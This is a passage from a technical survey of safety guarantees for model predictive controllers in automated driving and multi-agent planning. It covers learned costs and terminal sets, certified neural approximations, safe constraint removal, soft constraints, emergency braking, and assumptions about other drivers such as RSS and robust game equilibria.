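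Every solve took at most 40 milliseconds, within the 50 available. This was a large improvement on a robot-arm simulation in the 2020 paper, where solves averaged 235 milliseconds with a 30-millisecond time step. The test shows that a laptop can run, in real time, a planner that uses a safe set and plans five seconds ahead.

The experiment is much weaker evidence for the proof's assumptions. The pedestrian model assumes that people follow pavements and crossings at roughly known speeds, which Batkovic and colleagues call somewhat strict. Because the pedestrians were simulated, the experiment cannot show whether real ones behave this way. The proof also assumes an exact model of the ego vehicle, which the team did not have because the steering interface had a delay of 150 milliseconds and the GPS ran without its usual corrections. The team included the delay in the model, but the published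 controller has no extra margin for the remaining error.

### Checking Implicit Game-Theoretic MPC

In each intersection scenario, IGT-MPC kept a feasible plan throughout 97% to 100% of the runs. The four checks show whether a theorem supports these figures.

The starting state meets the requirement only if the car moves exactly as its model predicts. This can happen in simulation, but the optimization problem Kim and colleagues published has no margin for deviations. The state and input limits meet the requirement because they are the same at every step.

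The collision check fails because the planner uses one predicted trajectory for the other car. Even the oracle forecast does not meet the condition, because the other car also replans every 0.1 seconds and its planning problem has no constraint linking the new plan to the one it has just shared. In the race, noise in the forecast could make even an opponent that kept to its plan appear to have moved closer. The constant-velocity forecast that Kim tried later has the weakness shown above.

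The added step fails as well, because the problem has no terminal set. A plan may end at 5 metres per second just short of the other car, provided it keeps the minimum distance up to that point. The learned terminal cost discourages such endings, but the optimiser can accept a higher terminal cost to reduce other costs, and the network can be wrong. The backup controller may then brake too late.

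The high feasibility rate was therefore observed in simulation, not guaranteed by a theorem. Planners with the naive terminal cost lost feasibility far more often, even though they had the same constraints and the same kind of forecast. In a controller that met the conditions, changing the cost could not change whether a feasible plan exists, but here feasibility depends on what the network has learned.

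In the nine failures with the learned cost, either the planning problem had no solution or the solver missed one, and the published counts do not show which. Testing the shifted old plan whenever the solver fails would help tell these apart. If the old plan still satisfies the new constraints, the solver missed a solution. If it does not, recording the first constraint it breaks would show whether the forecast or the missing terminal set was the cause.

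### Guarantees for agents that plan together

Cars that already exchange plans could meet the forecast condition by taking turns replanning. Suppose two cars have plans that avoid each other and end with both stopped, clear of each other. Car 1 replans while car 2 keeps to its shared plan. Car 1's old plan still works because car 2's has not changed. Any new plan car 1 chooses must avoid car 2's, so car 2's old plan also still works when its turn comes.

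This argument fails if both replan at once. Two waiting cars could each plan to go because the other's current plan is to stay put. Each new plan would avoid the other car's old plan but collide with its new one.

*Learning Dynamic Games for Cooperative Iterative Tasks* proves recursive feasibility for a game-based controller by having all the agents share one complete backup plan. The agents repeat the same task from the same start, and they need one successful joint run before the controller can be used. Each new short plan must end exactly at a joint state from an earlier successful run, so the agents can follow the rest of that run to the goal. They switch to a new plan only if it satisfies every constraint and they all adopt it at the same time. Otherwise they continue with the backup.

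The stored runs serve as the terminal set, and with the shared backup, agents do not need to forecast each other. The proof does not require the new plan to be an equilibrium, which is useful because solvers for non-convex games often cannot certify that a plan is one. If the agents also reject any plan that raises any agent's remaining cost, no agent's total cost increases from one run to the next.

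In a simulation, three vehicles crossed a shared space with an obstacle in the middle, planning only 1.25 seconds ahead. Their combined cost fell from 5,833 in the first run to 1,549 in the fifteenth. At each time step, the method may have to solve a separate game for every stored state and every solver setting, and the current version is not meant to run in real time. It also assumes exact dynamics and reliable, synchronised communication.

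*Robust Receding Horizon Games with Additive Uncertainty* (2026) drops the assumption of exact dynamics and proves recursive feasibility for any disturbance within a known bound. With several agents, the terminal sets can depend on one another, so the method divides the shared terminal constraint into a fixed share for each agent. In the earlier example of two cars with a spare metre of road between them, each car could get half a metre at the end of the plan and stay within it whatever the other did with its half.

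These guarantees hold among agents that all follow the agreed procedure. A human driver at the same intersection doesn't follow its rules about turns or shares, so the ego car needs a reachable set for that driver and a safe place to stop.

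## Keeping the guarantee when part of the controller is learned

Neural networks make errors, so a safety proof for a controller that contains one has to bound the effect of those errors. The effect depends on where the controller uses the network's output. An error that could make a car hesitate if it were in the objective function can make the car hit someone if it is in the collision constraint.

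| What the network supplies | What an error can do | What keeps the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| The terminal cost | Make the car choose a poor plan | Hard constraints and a terminal set that do not depend on the network |
| The forecast in the collision constraint | Hide a collision, or leave the next problem without a solution | A set that contains everything the other agents might do |
| The terminal set | Let a plan end where the car cannot stay safe | A stopping manoeuvre from the end of the plan |
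| The list of constraints to keep | Drop a constraint that matters | A test that the removed constraints still hold |
| The input itself | Break any constraint | A check before each input, or a proven bound on the error |

### Errors in the cost

As the feasibility proof showed, a badly trained terminal cost cannot make the next optimization problem infeasible, because the cost only determines which feasible plan the car follows. This holds as long as the constraints and the terminal set do not depend on the network.

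Safety does not ensure that the car makes progress. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the usual condition for progress, which is that the appended safe step must lower the terminal cost by at least the cost of that step. The shifted plan then costs no more than the old plan minus the step just taken, so the optimal cost keeps falling as the system approaches its target. A network trained on game outcomes may not meet this condition, so IGT-MPC with a proper terminal set and forecast could keep the car safe but leave it waiting at the crossing indefinitely.

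The argument also fails if the controller relies on the terminal cost, rather than a constraint, to make the plan end in the terminal set. *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (2026) analyses controllers that drop the terminal constraint and give the terminal cost a large weight. From states where the optimal cost is low enough, the optimal plan still ends in the terminal set, and a larger weight makes this true for more states. If a network supplied the terminal cost, an error could move the end of the plan outside the set.

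Chatzikiriakos, Wabersich and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Soft Constrained MPC Value Functions*, rely on the cost even more. Their controller looks only one step ahead and chooses the input that minimises

$$\ell(x,u)+\tilde V\big(f(x,u)\big),$$

where the network $\tilde V$ estimates the optimal cost of a full MPC problem. An ordinary optimal cost would not keep this controller safe, because the objective of a standard MPC problem contains no penalty for breaking constraints. They therefore train the network on a version with tightened constraints and large penalties for violating them, so that states near the true limit already have a high cost.

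If each cost estimate is wrong by at most $\hat\varepsilon$, the network can rank two next states in the wrong order only when their true costs differ by less than $2\hat\varepsilon$. The penalty for using up the safety margin has to outweigh such errors, so the guarantee of Chatzikiriakos and colleagues needs a bound on the network's error and enough tightening to match that bound.

A neural network in the cost also adds computation and usually makes the problem non-convex, which makes it harder for the solver to return a feasible plan in time. The controller therefore needs a fallback for when the solver fails.

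### Storing a plan that ends safely

The shifted plan from the feasibility proof can serve as this fallback. *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks* (2023) uses it to protect a controller in which a network replaces the optimiser. The network outputs a whole sequence of inputs, and at each time step the controller does the following:

1. It simulates the sequence and checks every constraint, including the terminal set.
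2. If the sequence passes, it compares the cost with that of the stored plan and chooses the cheaper one. Otherwise it chooses the stored plan.
3. It applies the first input of the chosen plan.
4. It removes that input, appends one from the terminal control law and stores the result.

If the network outputs nonsense, the car continues with the stored plan. The cost comparison preserves convergence to the target, because a safe but useless sequence cannot replace a better plan. The check takes little computation because it simulates one trajectory and solves no optimisation problem. However, the method needs a safe plan before the car sets off. In traffic, the stored plan stops being valid if new forecasts make it unsafe.

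Brüdigam, Olbrich and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving*, protect a planner that deliberately accepts some risk. Stochastic MPC requires the car to avoid collisions only with a chosen probability, which allows less timid driving. Before the car applies the first input of such a plan, the controller looks for an escape:

1. It computes the state that the car will reach after this input.
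2. From there, it solves a second planning problem against everything the other vehicles could do. The plan must end with the car fully in one lane, not moving sideways, and either stationary or slower than the vehicle ahead.
3. If this problem has a solution, the car applies the input. The controller stores the escape plan, followed by full braking to a standstill.
4. If it has no solution, the car ignores the proposed input and applies the next input of the escape plan stored earlier.

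When the stochastic problem has no solution, the controller looks for an escape plan from the current state. If it finds none, it uses the stored escape plan.

The proof of recursive feasibility does not depend on how the first planner chooses its input, so an engineer could use IGT-MPC or a racing network as that planner. An error in the learned forecast would then affect only the proposed input, because the escape plan uses the worst-case prediction.

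The proof assumes that the other vehicles obey the traffic rules built into that prediction, and the fallback also relies on the ego car braking at least as hard as they can. The proof also assumes that a nonlinear car model and its linear approximation both match the real car, which is impossible when the car steers, so an implementation needs an extra margin. Brüdigam and colleagues give the stopping distance of a car that brakes at $b$ as $v^2/b$, twice the correct $v^2/(2b)$, but this error only enlarges the gap that the stochastic planner keeps. They tested the method in two simulated highway scenarios, one ordinary and one with an emergency.

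### Learned terminal sets

A network can also supply the terminal set, which is useful because the exact set is often too hard to compute. For two race cars, Liniger and Lygeros define the exact set as the joint states from which both cars can stay on the track forever without colliding. The joint state has ten dimensions, too many for the standard method, which divides the state space into a grid. So they computed a set for each car alone, which guarantees only that the car can stay on the track.

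A learned set may include states from which the system cannot stay safe. It may also contain a safe state from which no single step leads back into the set, so the previous plan, shifted forward one step, cannot be extended to end in the set. *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023) avoids the second problem by fixing the time at which the plan must pass through the set. If the current plan is in the set four steps from now, the next plan must be in it three steps from its own start, and the shifted plan already meets this requirement. Whenever a new plan also ends in the set, the controller moves the requirement to the end of that plan.

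Both this paper and *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) add a safe-abort procedure for when the controller fails to solve its normal planning problem. One processor executes the last feasible plan and keeps trying to solve the normal problem, while another computes a manoeuvre that starts near the end of that plan and brings the robot to a safe standstill. If the normal problem still has no solution when the plan runs out, the robot follows the abort manoeuvre. With a plan of ten 0.1-second steps, the second processor has a little under one second to compute the manoeuvre.

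*Beyond Terminal Constraints* proves that the robot then never violates a constraint, provided the second processor finishes in time. Allowing more steps for the abort enlarges the safe set and improves performance, but lengthens the computation. The guarantee also requires an abort manoeuvre to exist, so the learned set must exclude states from which the robot cannot stop. Around other cars, the manoeuvre must also avoid every place they could reach.

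### Bounding the network's error

Online checks take time and need a fallback. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) instead proves before deployment that a network stays close enough to a safe controller. It starts with an MPC problem that tolerates control input errors up to a chosen size $\varepsilon$, then trains a network to reproduce the MPC's control inputs to within $\varepsilon$.

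Let $L_x$ and $L_u$ be Lipschitz constants, which limit how far a difference in the state or the input can change the next state. An input error of $\varepsilon$ can shift the next state by at most $L_u\varepsilon$, and the shift can grow at every later step. The MPC problem therefore plans with input limits reduced by $\varepsilon$, and keeps the state at step $n$ away from its limits by

$$r_n=\frac{L_x^n-1}{L_x-1}\,L_u\,\varepsilon .$$

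The designer then has to show that the network's error never exceeds $\varepsilon$, including at states outside the training data. Suppose the error is at most $\varepsilon_D$ at every training state. Let $L_{\text{MPC}}$ and $L_{\text{NN}}$ limit how fast the outputs of the original controller and the network can change with the state. Moving a distance $\delta$ from a training state then adds at most $(L_{\text{MPC}}+L_{\text{NN}})\delta$ to the error. The bound holds if every state has a suitable training state within

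$$\delta=\frac{\varepsilon-\varepsilon_D}{L_{\text{MPC}}+L_{\text{NN}}} .$$

Alsmeier and colleagues tested this on a simulated chemical reactor with four state variables and one input. They allowed an error of 0.05, a tenth of the input's range, which required 6.4 million training states. The network cut the average computing time from 20.73 to 0.59 milliseconds. Over 100 runs, its largest error was less than 0.001, and neither controller violated a constraint.

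The number of training states grows very quickly with the number of state variables. Covering the reactor's state space took roughly 67 points per variable, including states that were later discarded because the MPC problem had no solution there. The race network in IGT-MPC has eight inputs, so using the same number of points for each would require about 400 trillion states. At 20 milliseconds per solution, one processor would need about 250,000 years to solve the MPC problem for all of them.

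Longer horizons are more restrictive because the margins grow. In a second example, with a drone moving vertically, the margin after 29 steps removed about 31% of the allowed height range and 37% of the allowed speed range.

The certificate also depends on correct Lipschitz constants. For the reactor network, Alsmeier and colleagues calculated an upper bound from the weights. For the original MPC controller, they measured the rate of change at 10,000 points. The true maximum could be higher elsewhere, in which case the certificate would not cover every state.

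Intersections pose a more fundamental difficulty because the best input can jump between nearly identical states. Suppose the MPC controller brakes at 2 metres per second squared in one state but accelerates at 2 in an almost identical state where the passing order changes. A continuous network gives nearly the same output for both, so its error must be at least about 2 in one of them. If the car's acceleration is limited to between −2 and 2, reserving that much for errors leaves the planner no acceleration to use. Chatzikiriakos and colleagues learned a cost partly because the cost in their formulation stays continuous where the best input jumps.

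### Removing constraints safely

A network can also speed up an exact solver by identifying constraints that don't affect the plan. This helps when the forecast contains several possible futures. Three surrounding vehicles with two possible manoeuvres each give eight combined futures, and the planner needs a collision constraint for each vehicle at each time step in each future.

Kim first trained a network to pick the relevant constraints and removed the others without checking them. In 100 simulated runs at an intersection, this cut the average computing time from 0.92 to 0.076 seconds, but the car collided in four runs, compared with none when the planner kept all the constraints. Kim attributes the collisions to relevant constraints that the network had marked as irrelevant. The reduced planner found a feasible plan at 99.79% of time steps, compared with 98.97% for the full planner. Removing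 constraints makes a problem easier to solve, so the feasibility rate can rise even when there are more collisions.

*SHIELD* (Kim, Nair and Borrelli, 2026) adds a test before it removes a constraint, based on that constraint's Lagrange multiplier $\mu_i$. A small multiplier means that removing the constraint should barely change the plan.

The test connects a change in cost to a possible violation. If the cost is strongly convex with constant $\sigma$, a plan whose cost is within $\epsilon$ of the optimum lies within $\sqrt{2\epsilon/\sigma}$ of the optimal plan. A constraint with Lipschitz constant $L_i$ can therefore change by at most $L_i\sqrt{2\epsilon/\sigma}$. SHIELD first tightens every removable constraint by a margin $\zeta$, so the original constraint still holds if this change is no larger than $\zeta$. The solver does not know the exact multipliers in advance, so SHIELD computes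 estimates $\hat\mu_i$ and a bound on their error, called the gap. It removes constraint $i$ only if

$$|\hat\mu_i|+\text{gap}\le\frac{\epsilon}{\zeta},\qquad \epsilon\le\frac{\sigma\zeta^2}{2\max_i L_i^2}.$$

The network only speeds up computing the estimates. If its estimates are poor, the gap should grow and the constraint should stay, so an error should lengthen the computation without reducing safety. One formula in the paper keeps the constraints that pass this test, but the theorem requires keeping those that fail it.

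The published proof has two weaknesses. It covers the removal of only one constraint, whereas SHIELD removes hundreds at once, and the small effects of these removals can add up. A stricter test would compare the sum of the removed constraints' multipliers with the threshold. The formula for the gap also assumes that the dual problem, which finds the multipliers, is strongly convex. The traffic example has 312 collision constraints but only 234 decision variables, so some changes to the multipliers leave the corresponding plan unchanged. This rules out strong convexity, so the certificate does not strictly cover that example.

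Kim and colleagues tested SHIELD in simulation over 25,000 planning steps in more than 150 scenarios based on recorded traffic. It kept 6.8% of the collision constraints on average, and neither it nor the full planner caused a collision or lost feasibility. The average computing time fell from 19.53 to 0.554 seconds.

Both times are too long for a controller with 0.1-second steps. The full planner avoided collisions despite needing almost 20 seconds per plan, so the simulation must have waited for it. In about 6% of steps, SHIELD could remove few or no constraints, mostly when the car was close to several vehicles. The reported averages imply that these steps averaged about 6 or 7 seconds. The other steps averaged 0.164 seconds.

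SHIELD also requires a convex problem, so another part of the controller must already have chosen between going first and yielding. It can't be applied to IGT-MPC, whose collision constraint and learned terminal cost are both non-convex.

### Soft constraints

Some designers keep the solver running by letting it violate constraints. A soft constraint replaces $g(x)\le0$ with $g(x)\le s$, where the slack $s\ge0$ measures the violation, and adds a penalty on $s$ to the objective. The solver can then always return a plan as long as the inputs stay within their limits. *BP-MPC* (2023), which automatically tunes an MPC controller based on its performance, adds slack because the tuning can otherwise leave the problem without a solution.

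Whether a penalty enforces a limit exactly depends on its type and size. Suppose a car minimises $(x-5)^2$, where $x$ is its stopping position in metres, but it must not pass 3 metres. With a penalty of 2 per metre of violation, it stops at 4 metres. With a penalty of 4 or more per metre, it stops at exactly 3, as it would under a hard constraint. A purely quadratic penalty always leaves it slightly over the limit. For example, a penalty of $100s^2$, where $s$ is the violation in metres, leaves it about 2 centimetres over.

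A penalty is exact if it gives the same solution as the hard constraint whenever the constrained problem has a solution. For convex problems, *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (2013) shows that a large enough linear penalty is exact. In the stopping example, the threshold of 4 is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier.

A learned cost can raise this threshold. If a network adds a reward of 10 for each metre of progress, the penalty must be at least 14. With a penalty of 4, the car would stop at 8 metres, 5 metres past the limit. The argument that errors in the cost are harmless therefore fails when collision avoidance is part of the cost. An engineer who uses soft constraints should limit how steeply the network's output can change and set the penalty high enough for that limit.

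An exact penalty preserves the guarantee only if the hard-constrained problem always has a solution, so the controller still needs a valid forecast and a terminal set. Otherwise, the solver may return a plan that passes through another car because every alternative has a higher objective value. If the problem is non-convex, the solver may also return a plan that violates a constraint even though a safe plan exists. The controller should check the slack before applying a plan and switch to the stored fallback if any safety constraint has positive slack.

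### Missed deadlines and emergency braking

When a plan is late, the car has to act without a new one, just as it does when the planning problem is infeasible. The online game solver lost drone races because its plans came too late, and IGT-MPC's solve times at the intersection leave little or no time to spare.

One solution is to plan a step ahead. While the car applies the current input, the solver starts from the state the car should reach next. If no checked plan is ready by the deadline, the car applies the next input of the stored plan. A solver that stops early may return inputs that break a constraint, so these need the same check as a network's output. The controller should discard a late plan unless it passes the check from the car's new state.

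The stored plan also has to keep the car safe until the next plan is ready. SHIELD's planner looks 14 steps (1.4 seconds) ahead, but its slowest solves take several seconds. If the stored plan does not end in a safe state, the car can run out of checked inputs during a slow solve.

Braking hard when the inputs run out is not always safe. Suppose a 4-metre-long car is travelling at 5 metres per second and is 1 metre from a crossing that is 10 metres wide. Another car will reach the crossing in 4 seconds. If the first car keeps its speed, it clears the crossing in 3 seconds and the other car passes safely behind it. If it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it stops 5.25 metres into the crossing, and the other car hits it unless the other driver slows down.

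In the racing simulations by Liniger and Lygeros, the car behind braked as hard as it could whenever the planner found no acceptable pair of trajectories. The planner had not checked beforehand that braking would avoid a collision, and the measured collision probability was about 0.005. Some of these collisions may have been caused by small tracking errors, because the controller that followed the planned path did not consider the other car.

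A safe controller checks its emergency manoeuvre before it applies an input that might make the manoeuvre necessary. Once a car can no longer stop before a crossing, the controller must replace braking with a checked plan that takes the car out the other side.

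## Choosing what to assume about the other agents

Every safety guarantee for a controller among other agents depends on an assumption about how those agents will behave, which the designer chooses. If the assumption allows a wide range of behaviour, the guarantee still holds when others drive strangely, but the ego agent has to leave more room or wait longer. A narrow assumption lets the ego agent drive close to the others, but the guarantee no longer holds as soon as one of them does something the assumption rules out.

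### One gap under four assumptions

Suppose the ego agent is a car following another, both at 10 metres per second. It reacts in 0.1 seconds and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It covers 1 metre before braking and $10^2/(2\cdot5)=10$ metres while braking, so it needs 11 metres to stop. It must keep a gap of 11 metres minus the distance the leader covers while stopping.

| What the follower assumes about the leader | Leader's stopping distance | Gap needed |
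|---|---|---|
| It may stop dead, for example by hitting a fallen load | 0 m | 11 m |
| It brakes at up to 8 m/s² | 6.25 m | 4.75 m |
| It brakes at up to 5 m/s² | 10 m | 1 m |
| It keeps its speed | It does not stop | 0 m |

These gaps depend only on the speed, the follower's reaction time and brakes, and the assumption about the leader, so a better planner or a better-trained network would not change them.

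A wrong assumption about how the leader will brake can cause a collision. If the follower keeps a gap of 1 metre and the leader brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the cars collide after about 0.7 seconds with a speed difference of 2.5 metres per second. If the follower keeps a gap of 4.75 metres and the leader stops instantly, the follower hits it at 7.9 metres per second.

### Anything physically possible

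The weakest assumption lets the other agents make any move that physics allows. The designer then treats the encounter as a game in which the others try to cause a collision. Let $g(x)$ be the safety margin in joint state $x$, negative when the ego agent breaks a constraint, and let $o$ be the other agents' input. The best margin that the ego agent can guarantee satisfies

$$V(x)=\min\Big\{g(x),\;\max_{u}\,\min_{o}\,V\big(f(x,u,o)\big)\Big\}.$$

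The ego agent picks its input $u$, and the others then pick the reply that is worst for the ego agent. States with $V(x)\ge0$ are safe whatever the others do. In *Deception Game*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) build on a version of this equation that also requires the ego agent to reach a target. They note that solving it has traditionally been intractable for systems with more than five continuous state variables. Two cars have eight if each is described by a two-dimensional position, a heading and a speed.

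The assumption also makes ordinary driving impossible if taken literally. On a two-lane road, an oncoming car may pass 2 metres to the side. If it can drift sideways at 2 metres per second, it can be in the ego car's path one second later. If both cars are travelling at 10 metres per second, the distance between them shrinks by 20 metres in that second. The ego car cannot reliably avoid a driver who is trying to hit it. Even the 11-metre gap is safe only if the leader does not reverse into the follower after both have stopped. A usable guarantee therefore has to exclude some actions that other drivers could physically take.

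### Traffic rules and foreseeable limits

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is the best-known attempt to write down which things to rule out. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). For a car following another, RSS requires the gap

$$d_{\text{RSS}}=\max\Big\{0,\;v_r\rho+\tfrac12a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\Big\}.$$

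Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to $a$ before it responds and must then brake at $b_r$ or harder. The front car brakes at no more than $b_f$. With $a=0$ the formula gives the 4.75 metres in the table. If the rear car might be accelerating at 2 metres per second squared when the front car brakes, the required gap rises to 5.16 metres. If worn tyres reduce the rear car's braking to 4 metres per second squared, the required gap at constant speed is 7.25 metres, so the guarantee also depends on an accurate braking figure for the ego car.

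RSS adds a similar rule for sideways distance. It also forbids cutting in recklessly and insisting on right of way, and it requires caution where the view is blocked. A car must avoid a collision that someone else has caused if it can do so without causing another. Within the model, if all cars follow the rules, they do not collide.

In an MPC problem, the RSS gap can define a terminal set for car following. If every plan ends with at least this gap, the follower can still stop behind the leader as long as the leader brakes no harder than the assumed limit. Brüdigam and colleagues make the same kind of assumption in their worst-case predictions, which assume that other vehicles obey traffic rules.

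The numbers in the formula are a matter of judgement. IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, covers the assumptions that safety models for automated vehicles make about other road users. It lists the kinds of behaviour that a developer has to bound in common driving scenarios, such as how hard the vehicle ahead may brake, but it does not set the values. Two developers can therefore both follow the standard and have their vehicles keep different gaps.

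This approach is practical because other drivers only have to stay within the limits. They need not communicate, solve a game, or know that the ego car is automated. An engineer can also compare the limits with recorded traffic, and a car can log every time another driver exceeds them.

### Staying near the equilibrium

A game solution can narrow the limits further. The ego agent computes what the others would do at equilibrium and protects itself against limited departures from that behaviour. Suppose the game predicts that the leader will brake at no more than 3 metres per second squared, and the designer allows for an error of 2. The follower must then keep the 1-metre gap if the leader brakes at up to 5, but the allowance does not cover an emergency stop at 8.

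Qin, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Game-Theoretic Multi-Agent Trajectory Optimization*, apply this idea to drones and air taxis. Each agent plans against an imaginary adversary that alters the other agents' inputs. For every future step $H$, the adversary brings another agent as close as it can at that step, subject to a budget $\epsilon$:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\|\hat u_k-u_k\|^2\le\epsilon^2,$$

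where $u_k$ is the input planned for that agent and $\hat u_k$ is the altered one. The adversary solves a separate problem for each step because a collision at any one of them would be a disaster.

In the experiments, each agent is a point that moves by a tenth of its input per step, and $\epsilon=2$. The adversary can then shift an agent by at most $0.2\sqrt H$ after $H$ steps, so the planner in effect subtracts this amount from the predicted distance. After 20 steps the shift is about 0.89 units, less than half of the 2 units the agents travel. This is too small to represent an agent that fails to set off. Covering 2 units in 20 steps takes squared inputs that add up to at least 20, and cancelling them all would take at least five times the allowed total of 4.

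Qin and colleagues prove that the robust game is still a potential game. The theorem requires identical linear dynamics, equal budgets and a cost that depends on the distance between agents. It does not guarantee that agents stay apart, because distance appears only in the cost. Qin and colleagues suggest changing the cost to enforce a minimum distance, but leave this for later work.

The robust planner adds its extra caution where it is useful. It moved two agents' paths 2.3 times as far from the ordinary equilibrium when they met head-on as when they flew side by side. Increasing the penalty for closeness instead moved the paths by similar amounts in both cases. The robust planner took 1.4 to 2 times as long as the ordinary one, and almost 2 seconds with eight agents. The experiments compared planned paths and never made an agent deviate, so they do not measure how many collisions the method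 would prevent.

Velasevic, Lanzetti and Mazumdar (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control*, replace the fixed budget with a penalty. The adversary may choose any input $d$, but incurs a penalty of $m\|d-u\|^2$ for departing from the other players' input $u$. A very large $m$ makes the adversary copy $u$, which gives an ordinary Nash equilibrium. As $m$ falls, the controller approaches worst-case control, provided that a separate penalty on the size of $d$ keeps the adversary's problem finite.

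Their simplest example shows why an equilibrium can be fragile. Two players jointly steer a number $x$ towards zero, with $x_{t+1}=1.05x_t+u^1_t+u^2_t$. At the Nash equilibrium, each step multiplies $x$ by about 0.98 for most of the horizon. If player 2 corrects slightly too weakly and the factor rises by 0.03, $x$ grows. When player 1 plans with $m=1.2$, the factor drops to about 0.464, so $x$ would still shrink with the same error.

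Velasevic and colleagues also simulated four vehicles driving in a line, with a penalty whenever a gap fell below 20 units. When the vehicles started 5 units apart, followers with $m=160$ opened gaps larger than 20 units, while the gaps of followers with $m=1{,}000$ approached 20 from below. When the vehicles started 20 units apart, the value of $m$ made no difference. A lower $m$ makes the followers more cautious, but the designer could not go much below 160, because the adversary's problem in this example is well posed only for $m$ above about 154.

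Their theorems cover whether robust equilibria exist, when they are unique and how to compute them, but none guarantees a minimum gap. Velasevic and colleagues deliberately chose the vehicle example outside the conditions of their uniqueness theorem. A designer can use either method to choose a more cautious plan or terminal cost, but the collision constraint still needs its own limits.

### Playing the equilibrium

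The next assumption is that the other agents play the computed equilibrium exactly. If the follower relies on the prediction that the leader will brake at no more than 3 metres per second squared, it needs a gap of only 4 centimetres, because it can brake harder than the leader once it has reacted.

Liniger and Lygeros show how to build a terminal set for racing under this assumption. They use the viability kernel, the set of states from which some sequence of moves satisfies the constraints forever. With two cars, how the set is defined depends on who chooses the moves.

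In their cooperative game, a joint state belongs to the kernel if the two cars could stay on the track and apart by working together. Two cars on a straight road at 10 metres per second with 1 metre between them meet the collision part of this condition, since both can keep their speed. The same state is unsafe if the leader is free to brake at 8 metres per second squared. The cooperative kernel therefore guarantees that a safe pair of plans exists, but the cars still have to choose it.

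In the sequential game, the leader ignores the car behind and chooses the best path that it can continue safely forever. The follower then responds. If the race starts inside the corresponding kernel, the follower always has a safe response, provided the leader drives its predicted path. Computing this kernel is awkward because the cars can swap roles after an overtake, which makes the predicted behaviour change abruptly.

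Liniger and Lygeros could not compute either kernel and used the single-car track sets described earlier. Staying inside these sets is necessary for recursive feasibility but not sufficient, so the simulated races had no guarantee against collisions.

*Robust Receding Horizon Games with Additive Uncertainty* proves recursive feasibility for agents with linear dynamics. Each agent plans a nominal path and uses feedback to keep its actual state within a "tube" around that path. It calculates the margin its own error could need in each shared constraint and sends its neighbours only that figure. If one car can stray by 0.2 metres and the next by 0.3, their planned gap must exceed the true minimum by 0.5 metres. The agents keep their dynamics and costs private, but they must exchange messages at every step to compute the equilibrium.

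The word "robust" in the title refers to disturbances such as wind or model error, not to a driver who ignores the game. Suppose a disturbance adds up to 0.1 metres to a car's position error at each step. If the car's feedback also halves the existing error each time, the error never exceeds 0.2 metres. A driver who makes no correction can be a full metre off after ten steps. The tube that bounds this error exists only because every agent runs the controller that maintains it. The shared constraints must also be linear, so they can represent a gap in a lane but not a free choice of who crosses first. The paper reports no experiments.

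*Game-Theoretic Safe Multi-Agent Motion Planning with Reachability Analysis* (Mai, Liwang and colleagues, 2025) allows nonlinear dynamics, which it approximates as linear near the planned path. It surrounds each planned position with an ellipsoid that contains the agent's possible positions under bounded disturbances. The agents take turns improving their plans, and an agent changes its plan only if doing so lowers its cost by at least $\varepsilon$. In a potential game, each change lowers the shared cost by the same amount, so the process stops after finitely many changes at an approximate equilibrium.

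The ellipsoids enter the objective through the penalty $\exp(-\lambda\xi)$, where $\xi$ is positive when two ellipsoids are apart. When they just touch, $\xi=0$ and the penalty is 1 for any $\lambda$. An agent can therefore accept contact between the ellipsoids if a shorter route lowers the rest of its objective by more than 1. Mai and colleagues prove that a test for overlap is correct, but the planner can still return a plan in which ellipsoids overlap. A user who wants a guarantee has to run the test on the finished plan and reject the plan if it finds any overlap.

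A hard constraint avoids this weakness. Outland and Arya (2026), in *Robust Game-theoretic Motion Planning over Extended Time Horizons*, tighten each constraint $C(\psi)\le0$ on the joint plan $\psi$. If agent $i$ can stray from its plan by at most $\gamma^i$ in each variable, they require

$$C(\psi)+\sum_i|\nabla_iC(\psi)|^\top\gamma^i+\frac{H_{\max}}{2}\sum_i\|\gamma^i\|^2\le0,$$

where $H_{\max}$ limits the curvature of $C$. Suppose two robots on a line must stay 2 metres apart and each may stray by 0.1 metres. A planned distance of 2.2 metres would be enough. Writing the constraint in terms of squared distance, the formula asks for about 2.22 metres, so the approximation costs little here.

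Outland and Arya apply the method to hostile spacecraft, including one that tries to shade another's solar panels. The game predicts which manoeuvre the opponent will choose, and the tightening covers disturbances around that prediction. If the opponent chooses another manoeuvre, its position can differ from the prediction by far more than $\gamma^i$, and the theorem no longer applies.

| Approach | Who must follow it | What the theorem covers |
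|---|---|---|
| RSS | The ego agent; the others only have to stay within limits | No collision among cars that all follow the rules |
| Qin and colleagues | All agents, for the equilibrium to be accurate | The robust game remains a potential game |
| Velasevic and colleagues | All agents, though each can choose its own level of caution | Existence, uniqueness and computation of equilibria |
| Liniger and Lygeros, sequential game | The leader must drive its predicted path | The follower always has a safe reply |
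| Liniger and Lygeros, cooperative game | Both cars | A safe pair of plans always exists |
| *Robust Receding Horizon Games with Additive Uncertainty* | All agents, with communication | Recursive feasibility and convergence under bounded disturbances |
| Mai and colleagues | All agents | Convergence to an approximate equilibrium; a test for overlapping ellipsoids |
| Outland and Arya | All agents must follow the computed plans | Constraints hold for every allowed disturbance around those plans |

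### How equilibrium predictions fail

An equilibrium prediction can be wrong even when every driver behaves sensibly. In the earlier go-or-yield game, the ego car may go first because going too would raise the other driver's cost from 4 to 100. That reasoning works only if the other driver has seen the ego car. A driver who thinks the crossing is empty expects a cost of zero from going, so they go. The ego car's model of the game had the wrong costs for this driver, so solving the game more accurately would not have helped.

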